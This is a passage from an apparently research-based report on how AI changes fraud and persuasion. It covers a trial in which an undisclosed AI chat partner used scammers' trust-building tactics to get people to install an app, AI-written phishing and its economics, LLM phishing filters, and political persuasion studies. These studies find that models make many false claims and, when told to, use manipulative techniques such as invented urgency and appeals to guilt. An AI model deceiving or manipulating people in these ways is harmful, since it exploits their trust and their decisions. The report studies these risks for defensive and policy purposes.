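Gressel and colleagues then tested whether software could build trust as well as a person. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. The researchers said they were studying how relationships form online and did not reveal that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

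The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (ten people) and the human partners with 18% (four people). Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a kind and attentive listener. Some had moments of doubt, but a simple excuse was enough to settle them, even when the AI forgot a participant's name.

Six more people installed the AI's app than the human partner's. Every participant received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

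The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle app respectively, so some participants may simply have found one of them more useful. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who did the chatting as part of their regular work. A scammer with months of practice might have done much better. The evidence on trust is firmer, because it uses several established questionnaires and the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The trial shows that an AI can keep people's trust for a week, but not whether it does so better than a professional scammer.

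When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that participants had already noticed the clues but had no reason to act on them. If so, an earlier warning might have protected some of them.

### How a less persuasive method reaches more victims

In the Braunschweig study, a person wrote much better phishing emails than the AI did, but the AI could deceive far more people for the same money. The table shows what $120 would buy at the study's click rates, using the two wages from the journal version of Heiding's profit model. It excludes the cost of building the software.

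| Who writes the emails | Emails for $120 | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,010 | 10% | About 400 |
| A person paid $2.25 an hour | 457 | 24% | 111 |
| A person paid $34.55 an hour | 30 | 24% | 7 |

AI can let targeted manipulation reach as many people as mass methods do. Each email still refers to its recipient's own work, as in traditional spear phishing, but nobody has to spend half an hour on each person. On Heiding's original figures, doubling the targets from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the total cost by only 8%, because most of the money went into building the tool. This makes tailored email much like the attacks that Herley classed as scalable.

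Long scam conversations could also be automated. A worker in a scam compound manages dozens of chats at once, and adding more means recruiting and guarding more people, whereas software needs only more computing power. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, raises the same concern about other frauds that depend on sustained conversation, such as impersonating a relative in an emergency.

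Skilled human work remains valuable when an attacker needs to deceive one particular person. A fraudster who wants a bank chairman to approve a transfer gains nothing from 400 clicks by other people, and would gladly pay for several hours of research to double the chance of success. Cheap AI makes a large number of ordinary people possible victims too, but the chairman is still at risk.

### What clicks and favours leave out

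A person who clicks on a phishing link has not yet lost anything. They may still have to enter a password or approve a payment, and many will stop when the page looks wrong. The thief then has to turn what they stole into usable money.

Heiding's model assumes that a click is equally likely to lead to money for every kind of email. Herley's explanation of the "Nigerian" emails gives a reason to doubt this, since a more convincing email also attracts people who will back out later. A method that raises clicks from 12% to 54% might therefore raise thefts by much less. Heiding and colleagues note that clicks on convincing emails could also be more likely to lead to money, since someone who has believed one lie may be easier to deceive again.

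A single compromised account is often enough to let an intruder into an organisation, as Czybik and colleagues point out, so the number of clicks may hardly matter. This weakens the case that personalisation makes a large attack more dangerous. If 4% of people click on a generic email, sending it to 100 employees gives a 98% chance of at least one click. Personalisation helps more when the attacker can approach only a few people without attracting attention. With ten employees, it raises the chance of at least one click from about 34% to 65%.

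Installing a free app is an even weaker guide to financial loss. It takes a minute and costs nothing, whereas most people would think before sending their savings to a stranger's investment platform. Gressel and colleagues accept that their 46% does not predict how many people would pay. The scam groups still trusted only their most skilled people to take the money. Measuring victims' actual losses requires police reports, company accounts and similar records.

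### AI as a phishing filter

Defenders can use the same models to check incoming email for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including every one that AI had written, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o, another leading model at the time, caught about a quarter of the phishing emails.

Claude's result is weaker than it looks. The researchers generated 301 of the 363 phishing emails with their own tool and the same set of instructions, so the test mostly shows that Claude could recognise one style. It caught only 81% of the ordinary phishing emails from outside collections. It raised no false alarms on the legitimate emails, but there were only 18 of them, so its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%.

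False alarms matter because most email is legitimate. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of emails are phishing, so 10,000 emails would contain 100 phishing emails and 9,900 legitimate ones. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) measured how newer models performed in English. The next table applies its detection and false-alarm rates to those 10,000 emails.

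| Model | Phishing emails caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89 | 238 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 990 | 8% |
| Grok-3 | 100 | 2,386 | 4% |

Even with the best of these models, nearly three in four warnings would be wrong, and users might soon learn to ignore them. In Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% to between 17% and 31%. Later models may do better, but a filter for a whole organisation needs a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

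Defenders also pay to screen every email, while attackers pay only for the phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9. If ten of those are phishing, the defender spends between 34 and 89 cents for each one, while the attacker spends about five cents on AI and sending. Screening can still be worthwhile, because at the median conversion rate in the profit model, a tailored phishing email costs its recipients $1.72 on average, which is more than the defender spends. At the lowest rate, the loss is only 44 cents, and the most expensive screening model would cost more than it saved.

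AI detectors catch far more phishing emails in tests than the filters organisations use. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff in which a detector identified 99% of AI-written phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues exposed the commercial filter in Braunschweig to 3,949 emails, and it flagged one. They recommend measures that still work after someone clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what any one account can do.

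An AI agent that manages a person's email can be deceived in that person's place. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that an agent's ability to spot phishing depends heavily on the instructions its operator gives it. With the worst instructions, agents failed more than 97% of the time, compared with roughly 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing tests.

Filters do much worse on romance scams than on phishing. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial content filters 250 AI-generated conversations that imitated the first two stages of a romance scam. One of the filters had caught 98% of fake tax demands, but none correctly identified any of the romance scams. The few alarms they raised were mistakes, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. Each message was harmless on its own, so the researchers suggest checking whole conversations for warning signs, such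 as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. An AI company might never see the talk of investments, because in today's scams a human specialist takes over before anyone asks for money.

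## Experiments on changing political views through conversation with AI

Political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to a realistic estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). An effect of that size supports the third premise of the bounded-reach argument, that effects per person are small. Conversations with AI have much larger effects, at least in experiments where people have agreed to listen. These effects seem to depend far more on how many factual claims the AI makes than on what information it has about the listener.

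### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one side of an issue drawn from a set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but on average stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

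The average effect was 9.4 points, which could mean that everyone moved by about nine points, or that one person in ten moved by 94 and the rest didn't move. Results on this scale therefore can't be used directly in the harm calculation as the share of people who succumb.

The next table shows how much various changes to the AI added to its effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
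| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, which a developer does after the main training run to shape how a model responds. The change in post-training therefore raised persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

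The researchers also post-trained models themselves. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely downloadable model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models. Training open models to imitate the most successful conversations added almost nothing.

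A small organisation could afford this method. At $20 an hour, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000. Anyone who obtained suitable transcripts could avoid that cost, which is partly why the UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from a later study.

### More claims, lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

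An AI that could search the web checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. An AI combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

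The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the AI persuades people. Telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all the conditions together, where more false claims were not associated with more persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

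### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before three national elections. Each participant talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale. The table shows the difference in final ratings between people who started with similar preferences but talked to AIs supporting different candidates.

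| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The two AIs moved people in opposite directions, so each caused only part of the gap. The effect on voters who opposed the AI's candidate was also larger than the American average. After talking with the pro-Harris AI for about six minutes, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Bailey and Torres (2025).

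Fewer people changed their voting intentions. In the American experiment, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. In the earlier example of an election with 5 million voters and a 1% margin, if 2% of the winner's supporters switched after such a conversation, a controller would need to hold about 1.25 million conversations to change the result, compared with the 20,000 to 30,000 that Vector Political had held.

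Voters may be unusually hard to persuade about presidential candidates because they already know so much about them. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Persuasive AI could therefore have more influence on referendums and local contests that get little attention.

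### AI against debaters and professional canvassers

These experiments compared AI with no persuasion or with other AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Most conversations were about one of ten British policy questions, while the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

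| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, then did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
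| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the persuaders except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Even the best individual persuader was an estimated 4.0 points behind the AI.

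In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

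The contest did not show the human persuaders at their best. Canvassers are used to speaking with people, but in this study they had to type. Nobody could paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A friend or a trusted doctor might also do better than any stranger. The donations are a weak guide to larger sacrifices, because participants were giving away a small sum they had just received.

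### An advantage in volume

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The number of checkable claims per conversation fell at the same time, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. At the 2025 estimate of 0.3 points per claim, dropping 25 claims would mean a loss of 7.5 points. The actual loss was 4.2 points, so extra claims probably add less when there are already many.

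This result is good evidence that the AI won by delivering more information, not by having better arguments or a better understanding of people. But the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its replies at the same time, so the effect of information can't be separated from the effect of speed. Long waits may have made participants lose interest in the replies. Participants rated the slower AI as more human, but they thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less.

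Persuasion depends on more than the quantity of text, since a leaflet can also contain 37 claims. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a conversation, an AI can answer each objection with several new facts in less time than a person would need to type one.

Software can supply this ability in as many conversations as its owner can pay for. World champion debaters are few, and at the £30 an hour they earned in the study, a 14-minute conversation costs £7 before bonuses. Squire's scam conversations cost a few cents at most. Skilled persuaders are therefore no longer too rare to do much harm overall through text conversation, although the software's controller still needs people who are willing to talk. Human opponents may also offset less of the harm than before. If the effects of two persuaders simply subtract,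 an AI arguing against an elite debater would still move opinion 4.6 points toward its own side.

### How much of the effect lasts

The first studies contacted people again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British experiments, and about a third in Lin's. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants the same questions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the fundraising experiment got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, and their donations showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

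An effect that lasts ten months is unlikely to come only from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But anyone hoping to change a society's views permanently would have to keep talking to people, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations add to the effect or only restore the part that has faded. A campaign for a single election has an easier task because it can hold its conversations in the last few weeks before the vote.

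The experiments probably overstate the effect of a single conversation in ordinary life. Participants were paid to take part, and many gave the AI their full attention for ten minutes or more. No opponent responded to the AI's arguments, whereas real voters also hear from the other side, which may have its own AI. None of these experiments measured what happens when two opposing AIs try to persuade the same person.

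### How much personal data adds

The second premise of the bounded-reach argument is that a weak actor doesn't know what would persuade each target. How much this matters depends on whether personal data makes messages more persuasive, and studies have had conflicting results.

The main evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or another person. According to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), the odds of persuasion were 81% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for a human without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to 64%. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information. Later experiments found that AI is much more persuasive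 than ordinary people even without personal data, so the data may explain only part of the gain. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite four experiments with 1,788 participants in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had more influence than generic ones, on subjects such as exercise and charity.

The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is weaker on political issues. The 2025 British experiments tested three ways of using personal data. One told the model the participant's opinion and their reasons for it, and the others trained models on such data together with facts such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly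 more persuasive than a generic one. In a study of 835 Americans by Dalmiere and colleagues, political texts that GPT-4 wrote to suit each reader's profile changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

Many of the estimates from Lin's Polish experiment are too imprecise to support either side. Removing personalisation reduced the gap between the two AIs from 9.9 points to 8.4, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9.

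Studies may disagree partly because they compare personalized messages with different alternatives. It is easier to improve on a weak message than on a strong one, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies found little benefit from personal data over strong generic instructions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the way researchers use the data also matters. Conversation may also make a profile less useful, because people reveal their concerns as they talk and even an AI that starts with no information can respond to them.

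The second premise therefore gives little protection in the case of political argument. A controller who knows nothing about the voters can send everyone the same chatbot and lose perhaps 5% of its effect. Personal data made more difference in the Braunschweig phishing study, probably because a detail about someone's job can make a fake email look real, whereas an argument about taxes doesn't need to look as if it came from a colleague. The political experiments also test only the wording of messages, and data can still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

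### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

All these studies measure persuasion, which includes honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation separately, using the method that Google DeepMind described in March. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read cards that favoured one option. They then made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements.

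The researchers told one version of the AI to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone. Another AI then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% from the version told not to deceive.

The version that manipulated more than three times as often was not generally more successful. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Explicit manipulation did strengthen existing beliefs more often in the investment task and reverse more beliefs about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more. These associations may not be causal, since an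 AI might resort to guilt when a participant is already resisting.

A company therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its manipulative replies, because a model that rarely uses these techniques may still be harmful. The eight techniques also don't include the most effective method in the other experiments, which was to make many factual claims, some of them false.

Results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and the US on almost every measure.

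### When people know that the outreach comes from AI

Using AI openly may harm political campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

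On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human in the US and 0.55 points less in the UK. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. Using a chatbot therefore harms the campaign's reputation without reducing the number of people it can talk to, although real invitations might produce different results.

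A party that wants voters to trust it after the election has some reason to avoid chatbots, or to hide their use where the law allows. A covert campaign has no public reputation to lose, so disclosure laws reduce trust mainly in the organisations that obey them.

Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them may not make it less persuasive. The AI in Lin's experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to, according to Nature Asia (2025). More specific warnings may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics in conversation when people thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave people some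 protection.

### Whether persuasion by facts is manipulation

An AI that openly argues for a policy with evidence is much more like a campaigner than a fraudster. If the evidence is relevant and true, this is rational persuasion under El-Sayed's definition, even when it changes many votes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such conversations could leave people better informed. Much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, so an AI might improve on the campaigning it replaces.

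In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. They also had little chance to check the claims, which came at a rate of 37 in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. The listener's judgement is therefore a poor safeguard against false information. This doesn't prove that participants were irrational, because people often have to trust facts that they can't verify on the spot.

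Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons. Third, people may assume that a case with many arguments is strong, without weighing the arguments. An AI that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is manipulation under El-Sayed's definition even if every claim were true.

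One-sidedness is a separate problem. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In court, both sides have lawyers, but a voter who talks only to one campaign's chatbot might hear nothing but true statements and still get a badly distorted picture.

On Klenk's account, whether a chatbot's persuasion is manipulative depends on its controller. A campaign manipulates voters if it trains its chatbot only to maximise opinion change, even if most of what the chatbot tells them is accurate. Correcting the chatbot's false claims shows some concern for giving voters good reasons.

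## Field trials of mass messages, advertising and nudges

In a field trial, researchers randomly decide who receives a real message and then check how people vote or act. Unlike participants in a paid chatbot experiment, recipients are not paid to read the message and can ignore it. Most of these trials predate conversational AI, so they provide a baseline for judging whether AI is more persuasive.

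### A voting reminder for 61 million people

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe a reminder to vote that Facebook showed to almost every adult American who opened the site on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a link to polling places, a button for announcing that they had voted, and photographs of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message.

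The researchers matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with photographs than among those who saw no message. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, is about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. The message without photographs made no measurable difference.

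The interval is wide for such a large trial because its precision depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. If the researchers matched the same share of every group to voting records, they had records for only about 63,000 people who saw no message.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder directly caused about 60,000 more people to vote. An increase of 0.39 pp among 6.3 million matched users is about 25,000 votes, and the records covered roughly 40% of registered voters, so the national total is about 61,000. This may be too low, because they assume the message had no effect on users they could not match. They also estimate that 280,000 more people voted because a close friend had seen the message. That figure is less certain, because each such friend raised a person's probability of voting by 0.22 pp, and chance alone could have produced an increase of 0.17 pp.

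Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) found that turnout rose by 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. They estimated that this added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. The similar results of the two trials make it likely that the effect is real, though neither trial measured it precisely.

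The reminder favoured no party, but a platform could help one candidate by showing it only to that candidate's supporters, without saying anything false. George Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000. At the 2010 rate, a reminder to about 138,000 of Al Gore's supporters there would have made up that margin.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012. For some users, software hid between 10% and 90% of their friends' posts that contained positive words. For others, it hid posts that contained negative words. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

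When Facebook hid positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of everything users wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06 points. Users wrote a little under 200 words each during the week of the trial, so the largest of these changes amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people.

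The effects in the Facebook experiment ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argue that even the smallest matters at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. This argument works better for votes, which are added together to decide a result, than for moods, since one fewer cheerful word from each of a hundred thousand people does not add up to one depressed person. The experiment would be more worrying if a few vulnerable users had reacted strongly, but an average cannot reveal that. Words are also an imperfect sign of mood, since people may match the tone of the posts around them without feeling any different.

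Much of the controversy was about consent. Facebook relied on the data policy that every user accepts when opening an account. The journal's editor, Verma, acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company did not have to follow the rules for academic research, but was concerned that people may not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. If manipulation can wrong people by the way it influences them, secretly adjusting what 689,003 people saw could be objectionable even without harming any of them.

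### Campaign contact near an election

Persuading people to change sides is harder than reminding them to vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in the United States, and adds nine new studies. The table gives the paper's averages for the earlier experiments.

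| Election and timing | Effect on support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |

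Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The highest estimate consistent with the data is about one in 175. Wherever possible, they used the effect on people the campaign had actually reached, so inattention explains little of why the effect is so small. They think that by then voters have heard the arguments they care about and mostly follow their party. Ballot measures have no party labels, which leaves more room for persuasion.

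Rival campaigns offsetting one another are unlikely to explain these small effects, because an opponent does not know which voters the researchers have assigned to receive a message and so cannot answer it only for them. Kalla and Broockman conclude that contact near a general election has almost no average effect to cancel. Their own trials of door-to-door canvassing also make it less likely that one more contact does nothing because voters have already had dozens. Most of the voters in those trials had received no other visit, and the average effect was still zero.

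Campaigns did better when they first tested which voters they could persuade. Working America, the canvassing organisation in the new trials, ran experiments early in the campaign and then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know*. The method takes money and expertise, and it did not find persuadable groups in every election. Still, it provides the strongest evidence in these trials that some groups can be persuaded even when the average effect is near zero.

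### Eight months of advertising, and six weeks without it

One pollster objected that field trials of single messages are like feeding people one potato chip and then testing their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered this objection by testing a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed them at persuadable voters who paid little attention to politics, and excluded some of these voters at random for comparison.

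The researchers compared 1.7 million voters in the target audience with 288,000 in the control group. People in the target audience received an average of 754 advertisements, yet turnout changed by only −0.06 percentage points (pp) (interval −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 pp among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those who leaned towards Trump. This 0.7 pp difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036).

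Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results from the original data in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. They found larger average effects with a different statistical method, but they attribute the difference to the method and do not treat it as a reason to doubt the original findings.

The campaign cost $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. The gain was 0.4 percentage points, so each additional Biden-leaning voter cost about $1,100. The advertisements may have been better value than this, because voting records show who voted but not for whom, so the result would not include any Trump supporters who switched to Biden.

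Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in March 2026. Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, donations or opinions of the candidates.

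An effect too small to detect in this trial could still be large enough to matter in a close election. People mostly saw advertisements for the party they already supported, which let Allcott and colleagues estimate how much those advertisements helped that party. They estimated a gain of 2 net votes per 100 Facebook users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, where a switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. If only one party had advertised, an effect at the upper end of that interval would have decided many close elections. Both parties advertised, so much of any such effect would have cancelled out. Across all users, the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 2.7 points in the gap between Trump and Biden, but many elections are closer than that.

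The trial was also a fairly weak test of persuasion, because only 26% of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Another group of Facebook users saw all advertisements except those that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. Removing these advertisements also had no effect that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. This does not support the idea that such targeting made these advertisements unusually powerful.

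*Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (2024) describes three British trials in which advertisements reached many people and drew fairly high engagement, but did not increase voter registration among the groups they were meant to help.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Nudges seem to have far larger effects in trials published in academic journals than in trials run by government. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public policy. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, a relative increase of about a third, and by 1.4 percentage points in the government trials, a relative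 increase of 8%.

They attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. To see how selection inflates an average, suppose a nudge raises a 17.5% response rate by 1.4 pp, and many researchers each compare 500 people who receive it with 500 who don't. Chance differences between groups of this size are typically about 2.4 pp, so a result must reach about 4.7 pp to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least three times the true effect.

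Two groups of researchers disagreed in 2022 about how much of the published effect of nudges is real. Mertens and colleagues pooled hundreds of results and found a small to medium average effect, despite signs of publication bias. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued that no good evidence for an average effect remained after correcting for that bias. The answer depends on how one models the missing unpublished studies. The government trials avoid much of this problem because DellaVigna and Linos had all the results from both units, including failures. The trials' results support a position between the two, that nudges work on average but much less well than in published studies.

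Most of the experts whom DellaVigna and Linos asked to predict the results of the government trials overestimated them, but those who worked on nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

A manipulator might influence people less than government nudge units do, because the units often encourage things that people have little reason to resist, such as paying a bill on time. Someone who wants people to act against their own interests meets more resistance, unless they can hide the harm.

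### From the laboratory to the public

Laboratory experiments measure how much a conversation changes the people who have it. The effect on the public also depends on how many people receive an invitation and how many accept it:

total effect = people exposed × share who engage × effect on those who engage

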